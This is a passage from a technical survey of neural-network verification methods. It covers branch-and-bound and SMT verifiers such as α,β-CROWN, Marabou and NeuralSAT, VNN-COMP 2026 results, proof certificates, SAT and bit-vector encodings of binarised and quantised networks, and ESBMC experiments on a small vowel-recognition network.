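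A branch-and-bound verifier computes bounds, splits the cases they don't settle, and repeats this on each part. α,β-CROWN, the best-known tool of this kind, uses gradient ascent to choose the slopes $\alpha$. The $\beta$ in its name refers to its inclusion of constraints from earlier splits in the bounds. The calculation is mostly matrix operations, so a graphics processor can handle many subproblems at once. Simplex is much harder to run in parallel because it moves from one assignment to the next.

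### Marabou 2.0

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that version 2.0 no longer uses the Reluplex procedure by default. Marabou is still an SMT solver that splits on ReLUs, but it now does two things differently between splits.

It now computes linear bounds at each new search state, using the latest variable bounds, and passes any improvements straight back to the solver, so it is partly a bound-propagation tool itself.

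Marabou has also replaced the one-at-a-time repairs with a procedure called DeepSoI. It starts from the relaxed problem, where each ReLU only has to stay between its lines, and tries to reduce the total error of all the ReLUs to zero. Suppose the toy network's output has to be at least 0.5. The relaxed problem allows $x = 0$ with $h_1 = 0.5$, which has an error of 0.5 because $\text{ReLU}(0) = 0$. Moving $x$ to 0.5 reduces the error to zero and gives a solution to the original problem. If the total error stays above zero, Marabou splits on the ReLU that it estimates to have the largest effect on that error. Wu and colleagues say that DeepSoI consistently outperforms Reluplex in their experiments, and that it provably converges to a solution if one exists.

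Much of the remaining speed-up comes from engineering. Marabou now represents a split as a change to a variable's bounds, so it never has to add an equation during the search. This change alone cut the running time of its simplex engine by more than half.

Marabou also accepts more kinds of network than Reluplex did, including ones with sigmoid and tanh. It handles these functions by step-by-step refinement, because no finite set of linear cases describes them exactly. Users can write their own constraints in Python. One group wrote constraints for Decima, a network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, to check whether cluster users could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved that they couldn't for most of the job profiles the group examined and found violations for some, which an ordinary robustness check would not have revealed.

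### NeuralSAT and clause learning

Marabou and α,β-CROWN split cases like SAT solvers, but SAT solvers get much of their speed from the clauses they learn when a case fails. Reluplex used part of this idea. If it had made eight nested splits and found that the fifth caused a contradiction, it could undo the last three immediately. Wu and colleagues describe full clause learning in Marabou as ongoing work.

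*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, a tool built around clause learning. DPLL(T) is the technical name for the "lazy" SMT design, in which a theory solver serves as the arithmetic component. In NeuralSAT, each true/false variable records whether a neuron is active. The theory solver uses an abstraction of the network, such as bounds on its neurons, to check whether the current choices can still lead to a counterexample.

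An example is the network with output $w = h_1 - h_2$ and the property $w \le x$, which linear bounds alone couldn't prove. Let $a$ mean that the first neuron is active.

1. The SAT component sets $a$ to true. Now $x \ge 0$, so $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = 0$, and $w = x$. No counterexample exists here, and NeuralSAT learns the clause $\lnot a$.
2. The clause forces $a$ to be false. Now $x \le 0$, so $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = -x$, and again $w = x$. NeuralSAT learns the clause $a$.
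3. The two clauses contradict each other, so the property holds.

With one variable, this is no better than trying both cases. In a network with 300 ReLUs, however, a clause that involves only three neurons excludes an eighth of all patterns, including patterns in parts of the search that the solver hasn't reached yet. NeuralSAT can also restart, abandoning its current choices but keeping the learned clauses. These clauses help more when they are short, because a clause that involves 50 neurons will rarely exclude anything again.

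### The 2026 competition

The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares such tools on the same problems. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT fourth (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

Each problem, or instance, consists of a network in ONNX format, a property in VNN-LIB format and a time limit. The organizers run every tool on equally priced cloud machines, and each team chooses between a machine with more processor cores and one with a graphics card. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. Speed within the time limit doesn't affect the score. For each benchmark (a set of related instances), the tool with the most points gets a score of 100 and the others get proportional scores, with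 a minimum of zero.

The true answer is usually unknown. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply a counterexample. The organizers check it by running the network, with a small allowance for rounding in its outputs.

The main track had 24 benchmarks, so the maximum score was 2,400. The top five of the 13 tools were:

| Place | Tool | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 |
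| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 |

The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, but this doesn't seem to explain the tool's high score. It got the full 100 points on each of the other 17 and lost points on only three of its team's own, two where another tool solved more and one where it gave an incorrect answer.

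Marabou isn't among the 2026 entrants, so we can't use the 2026 results to compare it with the current leaders. Wu and colleagues report that it came second in 2023 and scored highest among the tools that used no graphics card, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists it on 11 benchmarks. Of the tools in the 2026 ranking, NeuralSAT is the closest to an SMT solver.

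The table compares it with α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks. "Solved" counts both proofs and valid counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Solved by NeuralSAT | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone controller) | 275 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 963 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 183 | 186 |
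| SAT ReLU (encoded SAT formulas) | 100–35,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 63 | 123 |
| CORA (image classification) | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 151 | 152 |
| Traffic signs (binarised networks) | 905,000–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 137 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet (image classification) | 3.6 million | 200 | 136 | 177 |
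| VGGNet16 (image classification) | 138 million | 18 | 15 | 18 |

Results on the ACAS Xu benchmark give an idea of the progress since 2017. α,β-CROWN solved all 186 instances, which cover the original ten properties, within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, and many took about two seconds. Reluplex took hours or days on similar sets, though it ran on older hardware without a graphics card.

Better linear bounds explain only part of this progress. A deliberately basic entrant called SuperSimple looks for counterexamples and computes linear bounds much as α,β-CROWN does, but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139. But on a malware-classification benchmark, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, so splitting could have solved at most one more.

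A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its properties allow only a few pixels of an image to change, and a small enough change leaves most neurons in a fixed state. The drone controller's network is tiny, but its property must hold across a large region of the drone's possible states, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved more than nine of the 80 instances. The binarised traffic-sign networks are hard for a different reason, because their activations jump between −1 and +1, whereas a ReLU's output changes gradually. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples for these networks, but no tool proved any of their properties.

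NeuralSAT's fourth place also understates how many problems it can solve. It gave 94 incorrect results, 86 of them on safeNLP and eight on SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose counterexamples are deliberately hard to find. The penalties reduced its score on both benchmarks to zero. If it had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have scored about 1,866 and come third. The published totals don't separate false proofs from claimed violations without a valid counterexample, although only a false proof makes an unsafe network look safe.

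### Proofs that another program can check

The competition can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, whereas α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT may be right, but it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The proposers of the vision transformer benchmark also warn that it may not reveal unsound tools, because they removed most instances with known counterexamples.

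Vibecheck was the runner-up. Its developers had the AI system Claude write it over two months. It made no detected errors in the competition, while α,β-CROWN made one, but few people would want to rely on it for a safety case on that basis alone.

A verifier can answer such doubts by giving a proof with its verdict. A counterexample is enough to prove "unsafe", and Marabou can support a "safe" verdict with a proof tree that records its search. Each branching point in the tree is a split on a ReLU, and each leaf contains a short argument that its case is impossible. A separate checker then checks the tree without repeating the search.

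The arguments at the leaves use the Farkas lemma. By this lemma, if a set of linear equations has no solution within given bounds, then some weighted sum of them gives a single equation that is easily seen to have no solution within those bounds. The solver therefore only has to record the weights.

The proof that the toy network's output never exceeds 1 has one split and two leaves. In the leaf where the first neuron is active, two of the equations are

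$$h_1 - x = 0, \qquad y - h_1 - h_2 = 0$$

With a weight of 1 each, they add up to

$$y - x - h_2 = 0$$

But $y > 1$, $x \le 1$ and $h_2 \le 0$, so the left side is greater than 0. The certificate for this leaf consists only of the weights $(1, 1)$. In the other leaf, adding the equations $h_2 + x = 0$ and $y - h_1 - h_2 = 0$ gives $y + x - h_1 = 0$, which is impossible because the bounds again make the left side greater than 0.

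The bound $h_2 \le 0$ needs its own justification because it comes from the ReLU, not from a linear equation. Marabou records it as a lemma. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a lemma as a pair made up of a "ground" bound, here $-x \le 0$, and the "learned" bound that follows from it. The ground bound may need its own set of weights.

When researchers added proofs to Marabou, almost all of them passed the check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) reports that the check failed for only 77 leaves, where the recorded weights didn't lead to a contradiction. The suspected cause was numerical instability, since Marabou computes in floating point. Such a failure doesn't mean the property is false, but it does show that Marabou reached its verdict without a valid argument, which nobody would have noticed without the checker.

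The checker can have bugs too, though it is far simpler than the solver. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This makes it possible to prove that the checker accepts a set of weights only if the contradiction is real.

The proof tree grows with the number of splits, so storing it may take a lot of memory even for a small network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the number of splits can be exponential in the number of neurons. In 2024, Marabou's proof mode also worked with only some of its features, which did not include parallel solving. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition.

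The proofs also leave out Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the solver starts. If that step wrongly tightened the range of $x$ from $[-1, 1]$ to $[-0.5, 0.5]$, the checker would accept a valid proof about the wrong range. It also would not detect mistakes in reading the ONNX file. Even a correct proof covers only the real-valued network, not the program that runs it with rounded arithmetic.

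## SAT and bit-vector checking of binarised and quantised networks

If a network computes with small integers, a solver can reproduce its arithmetic bit for bit, so a proof can also cover the rounding. Developers quantise networks mainly to save memory, time and energy. Tesla, for example, designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 primarily for 8-bit networks, according to Henzinger and colleagues. Binarised networks are the extreme case, with weights and activations that are all +1 or −1. In *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020) cite speed-ups of up to 58 times over ordinary networks and a 32-fold saving in memory.

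### A binarised neuron as a set of clauses

A binarised neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products, and outputs +1 if the sum is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Take a neuron with five inputs, no bias, and the weights −1, +1, −1, −1 and +1. Each product is +1 if the input agrees with its weight and −1 otherwise. If $a$ inputs agree, the sum is $a - (5 - a) = 2a - 5$, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least three inputs agree with their weights. A condition on how many of a set of statements are true is called a cardinality constraint.

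To turn it into clauses, write +1 as true and −1 as false. "Input 1 agrees with its weight" then becomes the literal $\ell_1 = \lnot x_1$, and the other four are $\ell_2 = x_2$, $\ell_3 = \lnot x_3$, $\ell_4 = \lnot x_4$ and $\ell_5 = x_5$. Every group of three literals gives two clauses. For $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$ they are

$$(x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3 \lor y) \;\land\; (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3 \lor \lnot y)$$

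The left clause forces the output $y$ to be true if all three inputs agree with their weights. The right clause forces it to be false if all three disagree, since at most two inputs can then agree. There are ten such groups, so 20 clauses describe the neuron completely.

This direct translation is useless for larger neurons. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, it would need about $10^{29}$ clauses. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, use a sequential counter instead. It adds a variable $r_{i,p}$, which is true if at least $p$ of the first $i$ literals are true:

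$$r_{i,p} \iff r_{i-1,p} \;\lor\; (\ell_i \land r_{i-1,p-1})$$

In words, the count has reached $p$ if it had already done so, or if it stood at $p - 1$ and the next literal is true. For the inputs +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, the counter runs as follows:

| $i$ | Literal true? | $r_{i,1}$ | $r_{i,2}$ | $r_{i,3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | false | false | false |
| 2 | yes | true | false | false |
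| 3 | yes | true | true | false |
| 4 | no | true | true | false |
| 5 | yes | true | true | true |

The neuron's output is $r_{5,3}$, which is true. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs 5,000 extra variables and at most four short clauses for each.

Real binarised networks also contain batch normalization, which rescales the sum before the neuron takes its sign. The scaling uses real numbers, but they disappear from the formula. In an example from Narodytska and colleagues, a neuron with the weights +1 and −1 outputs +1 if

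$$0.12 \cdot \frac{(x_1 - x_2 - 0.5) + 0.1}{2} + 0.1 \;\ge\; 0$$

which simplifies to $x_1 - x_2 \ge -1.27$. The difference can only be −2, 0 or 2, so the condition fails only if $x_1$ is −1 and $x_2$ is +1. The whole neuron reduces to $x_1 \lor \lnot x_2$. This is exact as long as the deployed program gets the sign right. A program that computes the normalization in floating point might not if the result is extremely close to zero, but one that compares the sum with a precomputed integer always will.

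### The SAT studies of 2017 to 2020

Narodytska and colleagues tested robustness on networks that classified handwritten digits and had four hidden layers, one of 200 neurons and three of 100. Accuracy on MNIST, the standard dataset of such digits, was 95.7%. The formula for a robustness query had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. When each pixel could change by at most one grey level, the SAT solver Glucose settled 180 of 200 images within the 300-second limit, and an integer-programming solver settled 130.

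They also tried splitting the network after its first layer. One solver call generates candidate outputs for that layer, and a second checks whether the remaining layers could turn them into a wrong answer. If they can't, the second call identifies which values rule this out, and the search excludes every candidate that shares them. This reduced the average time from 77 to 34 seconds but settled 171 images, slightly fewer than before.

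The networks first converted each pixel to black or white, so a small change had no effect unless it pushed a pixel over the threshold. But as the changes grew, the networks soon stopped being robust or the solver failed to reach an answer. On digits with a photographic background, the two SAT methods each proved robustness for 138 of 200 images when pixels could change by one grey level, but for at most 21 images at three levels and at most four at five.

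Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, treated the network as a hardware circuit. Neurons in the same layer often have the same weights for some of their inputs, so the circuit can count the matches between those inputs and weights once and reuse the result. Finding the best way to share these counts is NP-hard, so they used a fast heuristic. For a traffic-sign network with 2,352 inputs and three layers of 500 neurons, sharing typically reduced solving times from over ten minutes to under five. When the layers had 1,000 neurons, the solver ran out of memory without sharing but finished in under ten minutes with it.

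Their queries asked whether any image could score highly as two different signs at once. For the 1,000-neuron network the answer was always yes, but the image did not have to look like a traffic sign. The largest network for which they proved a property had layers of 500 neurons. The property was an easy one, that no image scores at least 95% of the maximum for both signs, and the proof took 31 minutes without sharing and 41 with it.

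The fastest results come from Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*. They modified the SAT solver MiniSat to handle cardinality constraints directly, without counter variables. For each neuron, the solver keeps a running count of the literals known to be true and of those known to be false. In the five-input example, it sets $y$ to true as soon as three literals are true. If $y$ is false and two literals are true, it sets the other three to false.

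They also trained the networks to be easy to verify, by setting most weights to zero and penalizing high thresholds. A low threshold lets the solver determine a neuron's output after it has fixed only a few inputs. The penalty had a dramatic effect on their larger MNIST network, which has four convolutional and three fully connected layers:

| Penalty on thresholds | Mean threshold | Test accuracy | Mean solving time |
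|---|---|---|---|
| none | 148.3 | 98.9% | 2,443 s |
| weak | 4.3 | 97.4% | 33 s |
| medium | 3.2 | 97.0% | 0.009 s |
| strong | 2.7 | 96.3% | 0.005 s |

Every row used the same solver. The true mean for "none" is higher than 2,443 seconds, since 65% of those runs hit the one-hour limit. The new solver was also much faster than unmodified MiniSat, averaging 0.66 seconds compared with 226 on a version of this network trained with the penalty but without defences against attacks. But the network has to suit the solver, which can make it much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small colour photographs, the strong penalty lowered test accuracy from 54% to 35%.

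Jia and Rinard report that they verified binarised networks 338 to 2,441 times faster than the leading exact method verified real-valued networks of the same architecture, "with comparable verifiable accuracy in most cases". Verifiable accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably robustly. The binarised network had the higher verifiable accuracy in only two of eight comparisons, and in its worst comparison it reached 26% against the real-valued network's 46%. Jia and Rinard took the times for real-valued networks from an earlier paper, so the hardware may have differed, but a gap of several hundred times is too large for hardware to explain.

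SAT encodings work only if every layer is binary, apart from simple input and output steps. Many practical designs keep some layers at full precision. Amir and colleagues therefore added the sign function to Marabou, the SMT solver for ReLU networks. Marabou splits a sign neuron into two cases. Either its input is at least 0 and its output is 1, or its input is at most $-\epsilon$ and its output is −1, for some tiny $\epsilon$. The bound $-\epsilon$ stands in for "strictly less than 0", which the solver can't express. The method is sound only if $\epsilon$ is small enough that no relevant input falls between $-\epsilon$ and 0.

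These timings are now mostly of historical interest. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) returned to integer programming in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, applying it to MNIST and an aircraft collision-avoidance controller. They suggest that shorter verification times might justify the extra difficulty of training binarised networks. General network verifiers now accept binarised networks too, but none proved a property of the binarised traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition. Size alone doesn't make a binarised network hard to verify. By my count, Jia and Rinard's larger CIFAR-10 network has about 2.5 million parameters, more than any of the traffic-sign networks, although most of those parameters are zero.

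### Encoding several bits

Henzinger and colleagues point out that binarised networks are not very common in practice. Quantised networks usually represent numbers with 4 to 8 bits, and each neuron multiplies and adds integers, rounds the result, and clamps it to a fixed range.

The neuron from the C example, $y = \text{ReLU}(0.3\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2 - 0.55)$, shows how this works with four fractional bits. The program stores every number as a multiple of 1/16. The weight 0.3 becomes the integer 5, the bias 0.55 becomes 9, and an input between 0.95 and 1 becomes 15 or 16. Call the two stored inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$. The neuron then computes

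$$
\begin{aligned}
s &= 5X_1 + 5X_2 - 9 \cdot 16 \\
t &= \lfloor s / 16 \rfloor \\
Y &= \max(0, \min(2^N - 1,\; t))
\end{aligned}
$$

Multiplying two numbers that each have four fractional bits gives a number with eight, so the bias needs an extra factor of 16. The second line rounds down to four fractional bits. The third line is a ReLU capped at $2^N - 1$, the largest value an $N$-bit output can hold.

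An SMT solver can represent all of this with bit-vectors. The division by 16 is a right shift by four places, and the clamp is two if-then-else expressions. There are no exponents, infinities or NaNs, so the circuits are much simpler than those for floating point. Integer addition is also associative, so as long as nothing overflows, the proof holds whatever order the program adds the terms in.

To prevent overflow, the encoding has to give the sum $s$ enough bits. The product of two $k$-bit numbers takes up to $2k$ bits, and adding $n$ of them takes about

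$$2k + \log_2 n + 1$$

For an 8-bit neuron with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, this comes to 27 bits. Henzinger and colleagues note in their technical report that real programs usually use 32-bit registers for addition.

Small changes to the encoding can affect the solver's speed. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) reports that negative numbers slowed Bitwuzla down significantly. To avoid this, it rearranges each dot product to multiply only non-negative numbers and subtract once at the end. Bit-vector formulas can also be generated from a program, as in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) and the tool *QNNVerifier* (2021).

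### More bits are not always safer

The property for this neuron was that its output is greater than 0 for all inputs between 0.95 and 1. It holds over the reals and in single precision but fails with four fractional bits. For $X_1 = X_2 = 15$, the sum $s$ is $150 - 144 = 6$, and 6/16 rounds down to 0.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner drew attention to this kind of discrepancy in 2020. According to Henzinger and colleagues, they constructed a network that satisfies or violates its specification depending on the precision, and found the same effect in networks used in practice. A proof for one precision therefore doesn't carry over to another. One might still hope that a property which holds at some precision also holds at every higher one, but the neuron is a counterexample:

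| Fractional bits | Stored weight | Stored bias | Smallest stored input | Smallest $s$ | Smallest output | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | holds |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | fails |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | fails |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 0 | fails |
| 5 | 10 | 18 | 30 | 24 | 0 | fails |
| 6 | 19 | 35 | 61 | 78 | 1/64 | holds |

With one fractional bit, the weight rounds up from 0.3 to 0.5 and the bias rounds down from 0.55 to 0.5. The property happens to hold because both errors push the output up. With four bits it fails, so adding precision can break a property that held before. From six bits onwards, it holds because the rounding errors are small enough.

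### Simplifying the formula before solving it

The first bit-vector encodings scaled badly. Giacobbe and colleagues found that removing one bit from every variable halved the solver's running time on average. Henzinger and colleagues therefore compute an interval for every variable in the network and use these intervals to simplify the formula before solving it.

They use the intervals to remove branches of the clamp that can never apply. In the four-bit neuron, $s$ always lies between 6 and 16, so $t$ is 0 or 1. The clamp never changes it, and the encoding can simply set $Y = t$. (The condition printed in their paper for this case has the upper and lower bounds the wrong way round. As printed, it would also remove clamps that matter, so it is presumably a misprint.)

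The intervals also reduce the number of bits needed. For a neuron with two inputs and 6-bit numbers, the general rule gives 14 bits, but a value between 6 and 16 fits into six.

Their third technique, which doesn't need the intervals, reuses multiplications. If one neuron needs $3x$ and another $6x$, the encoding computes $3x$ once and shifts it left by one place to get $6x$. Such overlaps are common because the weights of a quantised network take few distinct values.

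The test used a 6-bit MNIST network with 52,650 parameters. The table shows how many robustness queries the solver Boolector settled as the permitted change per pixel grew. Lingeling and CaDiCaL are the SAT solvers that Boolector called.

| Permitted change | Queries | Old encoding, Lingeling | Old encoding, CaDiCaL | New encoding, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
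| 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

The median time fell from 8,803 seconds to 5, hence the claimed speed-up of three orders of magnitude. Part of the speed-up comes from the newer SAT solver, CaDiCaL, which reduced the old encoding's median to 2,798 seconds. However, these medians exclude queries that timed out, so the old encoding's figures cover mostly easy queries and probably understate the gain.

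Almost all of the improvement came from simplifying the clamp. With every optimisation on, Boolector settled 318 of the 391 queries. It settled 88 without the simplified clamp, 315 without the smaller bit widths and 316 without the reused multiplications. Removing the smaller widths also reduced the total time from 7.9 to 5.1 hours. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the smaller widths and reused multiplications create extra dependencies between variables, which hinder the quick local search that Boolector runs first.

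Clamps matter so much because each one that remains forces the solver to consider several cases, much like an undecided ReLU. The tighter bounds that made real-valued verifiers fast also help here. But a network with about 50,000 parameters is still small compared with those that real-valued verifiers can handle, and checking it became harder with each extra step of permitted change.

### Integer programs and error bounds

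An integer program can also describe rounding exactly. For the four-bit neuron, the step $t = \lfloor s/16 \rfloor$ becomes

$$16\,t \;\le\; s \;\le\; 16\,t + 15$$

with $t$ restricted to whole numbers, and a few 0/1 variables select the branch of the clamp. QVIP, a tool from 2022, works along these lines. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, class such methods as sound and complete but computationally expensive. Compared with a bit-vector encoding, an integer program can't easily express properties of individual bits, or a sum that overflows and wraps around. Most integer-programming solvers also compute in floating point and accept solutions that satisfy the constraints only approximately. An exact model therefore doesn't guarantee an exact answer.

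QEBVerif, a tool from 2023, instead bounds how far the output of the quantised network can differ from that of the original. It first computes a quick bound and then, if necessary, tightens it with an integer program. Such a bound can extend a proof about one network to the other. If the original network satisfies a property with a margin of 0.02 and quantisation changes the output by less than 0.02, the quantised network satisfies it too.

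This argument can fail even when the property holds. With six fractional bits, the quantised neuron's output is always greater than 0. The real-valued neuron has a margin of 0.02, but the largest difference between the two versions is about 0.0203, so even an exact error bound can't prove the property. The largest error and the smallest margin occur at different inputs, but the argument compares them as if they occurred at the same one. A bit-exact check of the quantised neuron avoids this problem because it doesn't use the real-valued neuron at all.

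Debbas and colleagues bound the same error using zonotopes. A zonotope represents each value in the network as a constant plus multiples of "noise symbols", which are unknowns between −1 and 1. Values can share symbols, which preserves some of the relationships that plain intervals lose. The graph of the rounded and clamped activation is a staircase with flat ends, and the analysis encloses it in a strip between two parallel lines. A slower version adds linear constraints that exclude impossible parts of the strip.

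They compared both versions with QEBVerif's symbolic mode, which does not use the integer program. The test used ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 or 10 bits, and a region around one input point. Plain zonotopes took at most 3 milliseconds on average. The constrained version took 94 to 691 milliseconds, depending on the radius of the region, and QEBVerif took 422 to 660. The table gives the average width of the error bounds, where smaller is better. The radius is in units of 1/256.

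| Radius | QEBVerif, symbolic mode | Constrained zonotopes | Plain zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| 13 | 74.0 | 111.9 | 175.0 |
| 26 | 435.0 | 705.6 | 1,108.4 |

Constrained zonotopes give tighter bounds than QEBVerif for small regions but looser bounds for large ones. All three methods are sound but can be far too pessimistic. At a radius of 19, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although finer rounding should shrink the real error considerably. These bounds evidently reflect the looseness of the approximation much more than the effect of quantisation.

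## Experiments with ESBMC on neural network code

ESBMC takes a program as input, whereas the tools for quantised networks above take a list of weights. Between 2019 and 2021, one group of researchers wrote four papers on using ESBMC to check neural networks. Most of the group worked at the Federal University of Amazonas or the University of Manchester, and Cordeiro, ESBMC's founding developer, co-wrote all four.

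### Vowels on a graphics processor

*Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA* (Sena, Bessa and colleagues, 2019) checks a network that recognises the five vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images. The group trained it on only 200 images, half showing vowels with added noise and half showing non-vowels. The paper lists activations for 14 sigmoid neurons in three layers, but the group's later papers describe a first layer of ten neurons, which would bring the total to 19.

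The network runs in CUDA, so the researchers used ESBMC-GPU, an extension of ESBMC for CUDA programs. They wrote operational models of the two NVIDIA library functions the network needs. One model multiplies matrices using three nested loops, and the other applies the activation function to every number in a layer. The pseudocode for the matrix model sets the running sum to zero only once, before all three loops, so it would give wrong products as printed. The group's 2020 paper prints a version that resets the sum for each entry.

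ESBMC-GPU reads `checkNN`, a program the group wrote that takes a network's weights and biases. The group describes this as verifying actual implementations of networks, but the formula is exact for `checkNN` and the models of NVIDIA's libraries, and it contains neither NVIDIA's code nor the code of any deployed application. The group also switched off the checks for array bounds, pointers and division by zero, so the experiments didn't look for memory errors.

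One set of experiments looked for adversarial cases, images close to a known vowel that the network misclassifies. The harness leaves all 25 pixels unknown and assumes that the image lies within a Euclidean distance $\gamma$ of a clean vowel, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. The assertion fails if the correct output falls below a threshold $V$ while a wrong output exceeds it. This requirement is weaker than robustness because the assertion can hold even when the network is wrong. For example, if $V$ is 0.5 and an image close to "O" produces outputs of 0.6 for "O" and 0.9 for "U", the network misclassifies it as "U" but the assertion holds.

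The paper lists 14 runs, which took between 1 and 63 hours each and 19 hours on average. Its abstract mentions 28 adversarial cases. Two of the runs allowed distances of up to 2.5 and 3.5 from a clean "O", which is only 2.449 from a clean "A". Both regions therefore include a clean "A", so even a network that reads every vowel correctly would fail those two runs.

### Neuron coverage

The same paper also checks coverage, which measures how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a network. The measure is based on modified condition/decision coverage, a standard for testing safety-critical software, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In a network, the neurons in one layer correspond to the conditions, and a neuron in the next layer corresponds to the decision.

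The definitions compare a network's response to two inputs. They use each neuron's activation potential, the weighted sum before the activation function:

- A neuron has a sign change if its potential is negative for one input and not for the other.
- A neuron has a value change if its potential keeps its sign but the ratio between the two potentials is at least some threshold $d$.
- A layer has a distance change if none of its neurons changes sign but its potentials, taken together, move by at least a set distance.

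Sun, Huang and Kroening had combined these into four measures in 2018:

| Measure | In one layer | In a neuron of the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | exactly one neuron changes sign | sign change |
| Sign-value | exactly one neuron changes sign | value change |
| Distance-sign | distance change | sign change |
| Distance-value | distance change | value change |

Sena and colleagues illustrate them with a network that has two inputs, layers of three and two neurons, and one output:

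| Input | First layer | Second layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −3) | −1.3, −1.8, −0.5 | −0.79, −1.37 | −1.417 |
| (1, −1) | −0.3, −0.4, 0.1 | 0.51, 0.09 | 0.353 |
| (1, −1.2) | −0.4, −0.54, 0.04 | 0.38, −0.056 | 0.176 |

Between the top two rows, only the third neuron in the first layer changes sign, while both neurons in the second layer change sign, so this pair of inputs gives sign-sign coverage. Between the bottom two rows, no neuron in the first layer changes sign, but the second neuron in the second layer does, which gives distance-sign coverage. The output halves without changing sign, so these rows also give sign-value coverage.

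Sena and colleagues checked whether the 200 training images cover at least 80% of the neurons. The images fell short under all four measures, and the check took about 20 minutes. For example, a clean "U" and a noisy "U" cover three of the 14 neurons under the sign-sign measure.

The result doesn't test the solver, because every input is a fixed image and the solver has nothing to search for. Running the network on the images and counting would give the same answer. High coverage also doesn't show that a network is safe, since a set of images can exercise every neuron and still miss a counterexample.

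### Fixed-point versions of the vowel network

In 2020, Sena and colleagues studied the vowel network again, this time with fixed-point arithmetic. They replaced each addition and multiplication with a function, such as `fxp_add` or `fxp_mult`, that computes the result in a chosen format ⟨I, F⟩, with I bits for the integer part and F for the fractional part. They also gave the solver the variable ranges that ESBMC computes by interval analysis.

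With interval analysis, 18 of the 21 searches for adversarial cases in the format ⟨32, 32⟩ finished (85.7%, given as 85.8% in the abstract). These runs took between four hours and five days. Interval analysis made almost no difference to the time. For example, the run for "A" at a distance of 0.3 took 4,649 minutes with it and 4,651 without. Without it, 18 searches also finished, but not the same 18, and the two configurations together found 19 adversarial cases.

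Every search that finished ended in a counterexample, so the experiment didn't prove the network robust around any image. The group reproduced the misclassifications in MATLAB, which shows that ESBMC can find real ones. They acknowledge that a network trained on 200 images is probably easy to fool. They also acknowledge that ESBMC took much longer than Deep Learning Verification, an SMT-based network verifier whose developers had reported times from a few seconds to 20 minutes on 12-layer networks. The two tools have never run on the same network, because the vowel network wasn't in a form that Deep Learning Verification could read.

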